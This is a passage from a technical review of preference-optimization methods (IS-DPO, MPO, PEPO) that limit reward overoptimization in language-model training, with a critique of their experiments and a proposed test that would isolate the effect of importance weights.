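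$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

The preprint has "max" where this formula has "min". A "max" would raise weights below $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and leave larger ones unchanged. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings describes clipping the ratio "to a maximum value", as does the preprint's text.

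Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether they treated the weight as a constant when computing gradients. Their proof keeps it outside the gradient, so the theory requires a constant. If gradients did flow through the weight, each update would also push down the probability of both responses in any pair whose weight is below the cap, since a smaller weight means a smaller loss. This side effect of the implementation could be mistaken for an intended effect of the weighting.

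### Results with Llama 3.2

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on human comparisons, and it matched human preferences on 75.2% of held-out pairs. This model labeled the pairs used to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. Nguyen and colleagues trained for two epochs with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and repeated the runs with three seeds. The gold win rate here compares the policy's summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

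They compared IS-DPO with ordinary DPO and three variants designed to limit overoptimization. Regularized preference optimization (RPO) adds a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, and another penalizes length. Chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO) adds a penalty that grows with the policy's average density ratio on its own responses, so it strongly discourages responses that the reference model rarely writes.

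The differences were clearest at $\beta = 0.01$, the weakest regularization. DPO, RPO and the length-penalized version reached their best gold win rates after 30–40% of the training data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept rising. $\chi$PO avoided this decline. IS-DPO's win rate kept improving or leveled off, and its KL divergence stopped rising at about 30 nats. IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at each value of $\beta$.

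In a separate test of the cap, the best setting was $\log\epsilon = 1$, a maximum weight of about 2.7. It gave a gold win rate of about 92% and the largest KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a low cap restricts the updates, while a high cap lets a few pairs dominate them.

They also trained on two dialogue datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for one epoch at $\beta = 0.05$. For HH-RLHF, they again measured the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, judged by a reward model and by GPT-4o mini (labeled "GPT-4" in the results table). They tested the policies trained on UltraFeedback on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, which grades answers out of 10.

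| Method | HH-RLHF, reward model | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

These gains are modest. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, IS-DPO's win rate was 2.9 points higher than DPO's, and the spread across seeds was less than a point. But each evaluation used only 256 prompts, and that sample size alone implies a standard error of about 2.8 points for a win rate near 72%. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO came second to $\chi$PO, and its lead over DPO was about four of the 805 instructions.

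### Why does the policy stop moving?

Nguyen and colleagues measured the average ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ on the training data and found that it fell during training. They conclude that fewer and fewer pairs contribute to the updates, which has an effect like early stopping.

The falling ratio is evidence against the claim that the weighted loss estimates the loss on new responses. Exact ratios should average about 1, so a falling average means either that the policy has moved probability to responses missing from the dataset or that another model wrote the data, which makes the denominator wrong.

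The distance also supports this conclusion. By the earlier rule of thumb, an accurate weighted average at 30 nats per response would take roughly $e^{60}$, or $10^{26}$, comparisons. With a cap of 2.7, a pair can count for almost nothing, but never for much more than it does in ordinary DPO.

The weights can shrink quickly. In the earlier DPO example, the preferred response gained 3 nats and the rejected one lost 7, so the pair's weight is $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. If the two had instead lost 5 and 15 nats, the DPO loss would be the same, but the weight would be $e^{-20}$, about two billionths. Under the log-normal approximation, the average capped weight would be 4% at 5 nats per response, 0.3% at 10, and less than a ten-millionth at 30.

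This also explains why the effect is strongest when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.01$, the log ratios of two responses must differ by 100 nats before DPO predicts even a 73% preference, so ordinary DPO keeps pushing them apart. The IS-DPO weight depends on how far the probabilities have moved, not on $\beta$, so it can end the process much sooner.

A smaller weight doesn't reduce the step size proportionally, though. Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which largely offsets a slow, uniform decrease in the gradients. This may be how the policy got as far as 30 nats. AdamW offsets a rapid decrease less well because its running average still reflects earlier, larger gradients.

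Smaller updates can't explain all the results. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still had a better win rate. It also tended to achieve more gold reward for a given KL divergence, whereas a lower learning rate would mostly make the policy follow the same path more slowly. The differences in weight between pairs probably matter too. Pairs that the policy has become unlikely to generate lose influence first, so IS-DPO, like WPO, stops suppressing rejected responses that are already very improbable.

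Two control runs could distinguish these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues report neither. Rescaling the weights to average 1 in every batch would remove the overall fade but keep the differences between pairs within a batch. Giving every pair its batch's average weight would remove those differences but keep the fade.

They also offer an explanation based on support. If the policy can write responses that the reference model can't, importance weighting leaves those responses out of the loss. They call this bias "a blessing in disguise" because it avoids updates based on responses without labels. The argument doesn't formally apply to language models with a softmax output, because they give every response some probability. The proof about the KL gradient also requires the two models to have the same support, so the bias can't occur when the proof's conditions hold.

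An informal version is more plausible, with "responses in the dataset" in place of "responses the reference model can write". Let $S$ be the share of the policy's probability on the kinds of responses in the dataset. The weighted loss is then roughly $S^2$ times the average loss on pairs of those kinds, because both responses in a pair have to be of those kinds. In the exploit example, $S$ is one half, so the updates shrink to a quarter of their size. The formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for this argument rescales the probabilities of the covered responses to sum to 1, which removes $S^2$, so the formula doesn't show the shrinking. Weighting makes the updates smaller, but they can still move probability to missing responses.

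Even so, an automatic safeguard against overoptimization is useful because it is hard to tell when to stop DPO training. When Barla and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs, the policy was worse than at some other checkpoints. In their runs, higher held-out loss correlated with better win rates.

### Maximum preference optimization

Some methods use the term "importance sampling" for weights that do not correct toward the current policy. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) weights individual tokens to imitate an ideal dataset. Maximum preference optimization (MPO), an earlier method from Jiang and colleagues, applies weights to the choice between two given responses.

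MPO treats a prompt and its two responses as a situation with two possible actions, ranking one response first or the other. The policy's probability of ranking the preferred response first is

$$\pi^p = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x) + \pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

A recorded comparison shows the outcome of both actions, so Jiang and colleagues treat the data as if another policy had chosen each action half the time. The importance ratio is then $\pi^p/0.5$, which cannot exceed 2. Averaging over both actions reduces the objective to maximizing $\pi^p$. The weights are stable because they don't change how often each pair appears, but for the same reason they don't correct for the policy's new responses.

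A different weakness of the objective is that its gradient is proportional to $\pi^p(1-\pi^p)$, so it is small whenever the policy strongly favors either response, including the wrong one. This factor is 0.045 when the responses' log-probabilities differ by 3 nats and about two billionths when they differ by 20. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a logistic loss and switching to this objective later.

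The method adds an ordinary likelihood loss on the supervised fine-tuning data to limit how far the policy moves. This loss can penalize a shift that leaves DPO's squared term unchanged. If a policy halves the probability of every reference response, $\rho$ stays at zero but the likelihood loss rises by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The method also saves memory because it doesn't need a reference model.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, then trained it on HH-RLHF preferences, which have little to do with mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 64.8% before preference training, 58.9% after DPO and 67.1% after MPO. On the harder MATH benchmark, the corresponding figures were 17.0%, 12.9% and 16.0%. These results show that MPO preserved earlier skills, but not that it prevented overoptimization of a learned reward. MPO's penalty also involved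 training on the mathematics data again, which may explain some of its advantage.

### When the data came from another model

IS-DPO divides the policy's probability of a response by the reference model's, but other models wrote the responses in both dialogue datasets. The weights in those experiments therefore measured how much training had changed the policy, not how much the policy differed from the models that wrote the responses.

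Barla and colleagues designed an example that shows how large this mismatch can be. It has three possible responses, and the second is best. They make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, respectively, but the reference model generates the third 99.95% of the time and the other two 0.025% of the time each. IS-DPO would start by giving every response a weight of 1, but the correct density ratios are about 0.0003 for the second response and 33 for the third.

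They compared DPO and $\chi$PO with their ensemble method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), on the example, but didn't test IS-DPO. $\chi$PO failed because the reference model rarely generated the best response, which made its high estimated reward seem unreliable. DPO also failed, because it could overestimate one of the rarely compared responses. PEPO found the best response once it had enough data. When the reference model and the data matched, $\chi$PO and PEPO both beat DPO.

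PEPO trains its policies on separate parts of the data with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then corrects each policy's probabilities by an amount that depends on the policy and the prompt, scores each response by its lowest corrected probability, and rescales the scores to sum to 1.

Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If we ignore the correction and take the lower probability for each response, we get 50%, 10% and 10%, which rescale to 71%, 14% and 14%. If one policy overestimates a response because of a few misleading comparisons, the response's final probability can't rise much unless the other policy also gives it a high probability.

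These scores can't be summed over all possible texts, so PEPO samples a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any policy gives it divided by the value the sampling policy gives it. In the example, it would accept 70% of samples. With language models, the acceptance rate fell toward zero as training continued and the policies diverged. Generating and judging answers to AlpacaEval 2 this way took about 80 hours on one GPU. In their main experiments, Barla and colleagues instead applied the rule to each token separately, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours on the same kind of GPU.

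PEPO's theoretical guarantee also requires a minimum number of policies, and the practical version uses fewer. For one prompt, 20 responses and 95% confidence, the minimum is 32. In a test with 20 responses, Barla and colleagues got the best results with three policies, because every additional policy leaves less data for each. With language models, two or three policies were enough to prevent the late drop in win rate.

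## Does reweighting bring the proxy reward closer to the gold reward?

Reweighting brought the proxy reward closer to the true reward in a two-dimensional problem studied by Ackermann and colleagues. The main studies with language models don't show whether it does the same for them, because they measured the quality of the final policy, which can improve even when the proxy and gold rewards agree less.

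### Four measures of agreement

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. Testing a correction for policy shift requires pairs from the current policy. *Correlation* and *calibration* also use the size of the scores. Correlation measures whether responses with higher proxy scores tend to have higher gold scores, and calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The *proxy-gold gap* is the difference between the average proxy score and the average gold score once the policy has moved a given KL divergence. The *gold win rate* of the final policy measures the reward model only through the policy it trained. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the result therefore depends on the training algorithm, compute and many other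 settings.

Suppose responses are poor, good or excellent, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reward model wrongly scores good responses above excellent ones, giving 0, 2 and 1. The SFT model's responses are 80% poor, 10% good and 10% excellent. A developer trains the SFT model to the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, then trains again with the same reward model, this time measuring the KL penalty from that new policy. The win rate is measured against a reference response between poor and good in quality. Ranking accuracy counts only pairs of responses that differ in quality.

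| Measure | SFT model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 0 | 0.37 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Ranking accuracy on the policy's own pairs | 94% | 80% | 55% |
| Correlation of proxy and gold | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Average proxy score minus average gold score | 0 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Gold win rate | 20% | 56% | 89% |

The win rate rises because the policy stops writing poor responses. The other measures get worse because more and more of its pairs compare a good response with an excellent one, the comparison the reward model gets wrong. After two rounds, only 11% of responses are excellent, about the same as at the start.

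The reward model never changed in this example. If a developer had also refitted it between rounds and looked only at win rates, they might have credited the refit for an improvement that came from moving the anchor. One could make the same mistake with OCRM, where moving the anchor without refitting produced most of the gain.

### What the weighting studies measured

The table lists the measures in each study's main results. A dash means that the main results don't include that measure.

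| Study | Ranking accuracy on policy pairs | Correlation or calibration | Proxy and gold at a given KL | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, two-dimensional problem | Yes | — | — | True reward |
| Ackermann and colleagues, language models | — | — | Gold score only | Gold win rate |
| Zhou and colleagues, WPO | — | — | — | Win rate with a GPT-4 judge |
| Wang and colleagues, WPO with a stronger model's responses | — | — | — | Scores on two chat benchmarks |
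| Vu and colleagues, WPO for speech | — | — | — | Word error rate |
| Nguyen and colleagues, IS-DPO | — | — | Gold win rate only | Gold win rate and chat benchmarks |
| Malmir and colleagues, advertising | — | Error in predicted click rates | — | Choice of the best system |

None of these studies compared a weighted and an unweighted reward model on fresh pairs from a trained language policy. Mandal and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of reward models trained with worst-case weights, but on a fixed benchmark. Malmir and colleagues come closest to direct evidence, but they studied ad clicks and much smaller shifts.

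The studies that plot gold results against KL divergence leave out the proxy score, so they don't show the gap either. Plotting the gap would take care, because each refitted reward model can have a different zero point and spread. Wolf and colleagues standardize the scores before comparing proxy and gold.

### How much accuracy is there to recover?

New comparisons from the current policy give a rough upper limit on what reweighting the old ones could achieve. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on the same prompts with different mixtures of comparisons. Some pairs came from the initial policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the others came from UltraFeedback and were written by other models. A gold reward model labeled all the pairs.

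| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 17.5 points less accurate on the policy's pairs than on UltraFeedback's. Replacing all of its training data with the policy's own pairs recovered only 7.3 of those points, so weights could not fix most of the drop. Two responses from the same small model are probably often similar in quality, which makes them hard for any reward model to rank. Replacing half of the data recovered 5.3 points and barely lowered accuracy on the UltraFeedback pairs.

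The policy in this experiment hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning, so the shift was between different models rather than between earlier and later versions of one policy. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model could cause a larger drop. Nie and colleagues' reward model lost about 15 points on later batches of chat comparisons, though new prompts may explain some of the loss.

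Accuracy on the old and new distributions can even move in opposite directions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones and tested them on other preference datasets. With one method, a large model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset was 15.7 points less accurate than the small model on HelpSteer3's test set, but 10.0 and 6.3 points more accurate on two other datasets. The shift was between datasets rather than from policy drift, but the result is a reason to test a weighted reward model on the distribution that the weights are meant to correct toward.

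Wolf and colleagues tracked the effect of new comparisons over four rounds of training, but reported scores rather than ranking accuracy. Besides average scores, they measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the distributions of standardized proxy and gold scores, on 2,000 unseen prompts. The MMD fell early in each round and rose again once the policy had moved far, most rapidly in the first round. New comparisons therefore delayed the divergence between the two rewards but did not remove it, and the average scores did not show all of the divergence that remained.

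The discrepancy can also miss errors because it doesn't compare scores response by response. In the example above, the SFT model's proxy and gold scores have identical distributions (80% zeros, 10% ones and 10% twos), so the MMD would be zero even though the reward model confuses good and excellent responses.

A better reward model can also fail to help if it is introduced too late in training. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, as OCRM does, instead of restarting from the SFT model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Those rounds used new comparisons, but the policy had already overoptimized earlier reward models and its responses had become less varied. The KL penalty in these runs was very weak, which made the early overoptimization worse than it would be in most training.

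### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

An early test found a moderate link between a proxy reward model's accuracy and the improvement from training on it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, the researchers divided the improvement from training on the proxy by the improvement from training on the gold model. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy was 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Still, proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

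They also measured accuracy on responses from the model they were about to optimize. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but fell to 0.64 for best-of-$n$. The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model had written them. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response was among the best for its prompt and the rejected one was of middling quality. Harder optimization produces better responses, so the reward model has to tell good responses apart. This is a reason to care about errors on the trained policy's pairs, even though sampling from the untrained policy didn't help much.

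Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model needs to spread its scores far enough apart as well as rank responses accurately. They measured this spread by *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, after putting all reward models on a common scale. They proved a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound scales as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it. To test this, they squeezed the gold reward's scores together without changing any ranking. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did.

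Across the six reward models, accuracy on the policy's pairs had a correlation of −0.28 with the improvement in gold reward after one pass through the prompts, and variance had a correlation of 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy (on both kinds of pairs) had a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation depends heavily on including the squeezed model, and six models are too few for a precise estimate. More accurate reward models tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

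In the earlier table, variance doubled from 0.31 to 0.63 as the share of the policy's own pairs rose from zero to 100%. New comparisons therefore improved the reward model in two ways. Reweighting old comparisons might also spread out the scores of the current policy's responses, and the gold reward could then rise faster even if no ranking improved.

Some reward model errors even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy initially writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first makes the policy concentrate on the mediocre response, and it can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

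They also proved that errors on responses the initial policy rarely writes have little effect on training. However, the maximum initial probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exploit that starts out rare and becomes common during long training.

They also tested whether weighting makes accuracy a better predictor of the improvement in gold reward. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and multiplied each test pair's contribution to accuracy by the length-normalized likelihoods of its responses, the same basic weight that WPO uses in training. This didn't consistently help. Not penalizing a wrong ranking when the reward model scored the worse response below the policy's average usually did, since training wouldn't make such a response more likely. Even so, no version of accuracy had a rank correlation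 above 0.4 with the improvement in gold reward, and some correlations were negative. The likelihood weights used the initial policy and left out the data-generating model's likelihood, so exact weights for a later policy might do better.

Ranking accuracy on the policy's pairs is still the right way to judge the weights. If the weights don't improve this accuracy, any improvement in the policy probably has another cause.

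### A reward measured throughout training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the November 2026 study of mathematics problems, shows how a developer can track this during a run. The researchers checked every sampled answer against the answer key in every run, but used the result as the reward only when the answer key was the reward being tested. This let them compare two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model.

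The calibrated judge had a lower calibration error than the conventional one and was slightly better at ranking, with a 95.6% chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, compared with 94.3%. But the policies trained with the two judges did not clearly differ in accuracy. On a standard test, accuracy was 76.8% with the calibrated judge and 75.5% with the conventional one, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.5 to 3.1 points. One reason is that in 57% of the groups of eight answers to a problem, the answers were all right or all wrong. The policy learns from differences within a group, so a more accurate judge could add little in those groups.

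In a separate run on only difficult problems, the calibrated judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time, so a shift toward harder problems can break calibration while ranking stays fairly good.

The study didn't test a reweighted reward model. It used one seed per reward, and the judge's developer carried it out. Its controls are worth copying, though, because they show how much room there was for a better reward to help. Accuracy was 72.8% with a random reward and 76.9% with training directly on the answer key.

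### A test that would isolate the weights

The most informative experiment would refit the reward model in four ways and keep everything else the same.

| Comparisons | Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Old | True importance weights | The method under test |
| Old | All equal | Shows the effect of retraining alone |
| Old | True weights, randomly reassigned to other comparisons | Shows the effect of uneven weights unrelated to the policy |
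| New pairs from the current policy | All equal | Shows how much fresh labels would help |

Reassigning the weights among the training examples keeps their effective sample size but breaks their connection to the policy. If the reassigned weights bring the proxy reward as close to the gold reward as the true weights do, any improvement doesn't come from that connection.

The test should start without further reinforcement learning. The developer saves one partly trained policy, refits the reward model in each of the four ways with several random seeds, and measures accuracy on the same fresh pairs from that policy. If two reward models disagree on a tenth of 10,000 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Refitting took 42 minutes in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, so ten seeds would take about seven hours for each row of the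 table.

The results would show how much of the possible gain the weights recover. For instance, if accuracy were 58.7% with equal weights, 61% with true weights and 66% with new labels, the weights would have recovered about a third of that gain.

Comparing win rates would require far more runs. If they vary by 2 points between seeds, it would take about 26 independent runs of each method for the 1.1-point difference between two rounds of OCRM and the moving anchor to reach two standard errors.

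The developer should repeat the test at several distances and with several degrees of tempering. At 1 nat per response, exact weights still leave thousands of effective comparisons, so the test could detect a real benefit. At 40 nats, raising the weights to the power 0.001 makes them so similar that the true and equal versions would probably give the same result, which would be little evidence about importance weighting in general.

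Policy training then starts from the same saved policy for every version, with the same anchor moves and the same resets of the value function and optimizer. The saved policy should come from before the gold reward peaks, since Wolf and colleagues found that badly overoptimized policies were hard to recover even with new labels. During training, the developer records reward variance and all four measures of agreement, and should measure ranking accuracy on both a shared set of pairs and each policy's own pairs, because accuracy on a policy's own pairs can change even when the reward model doesn't.

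### What a gold model can't show

A gold reward model makes this test practical, but a proxy that agrees with it may not agree with people. Gold labels usually lack the disagreements and careless choices found in human labels, so a method that works well with a gold model could still overfit to human mistakes that receive large weights.

The gold model is also a learned reward model, and after a long training run, the policy's responses may be as far from its training data as from the proxy's. The experiment defines the gold score as correct, so it can't detect exploits that both models overrate. *Open Problems* raises a similar concern about human feedback, where the people who supply the training signal also judge the result, so their mistakes affect both training and evaluation.

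The gold model that Nguyen and colleagues used agreed with human preferences on 75.2% of held-out pairs. If a proxy's mistakes were unrelated to those of such a gold model, raising the proxy's agreement with the gold model from 66% to 70% would raise its agreement with people only from about 58% to 60%. The gain could be even smaller, because the proxy learns the gold model's mistakes by training on the gold model's labels.

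Using a different judge for the final evaluation would reveal some of these shared mistakes. Shang and colleagues repeated their experiments with another gold model and with a GPT model judging the policies, and found similar trends. A weighting experiment could do the same and add human labels for a few thousand pairs of responses from the final policy. It could also include problems with an answer key, which can be graded without a reward model, though correctness is only part of what people want from a response.
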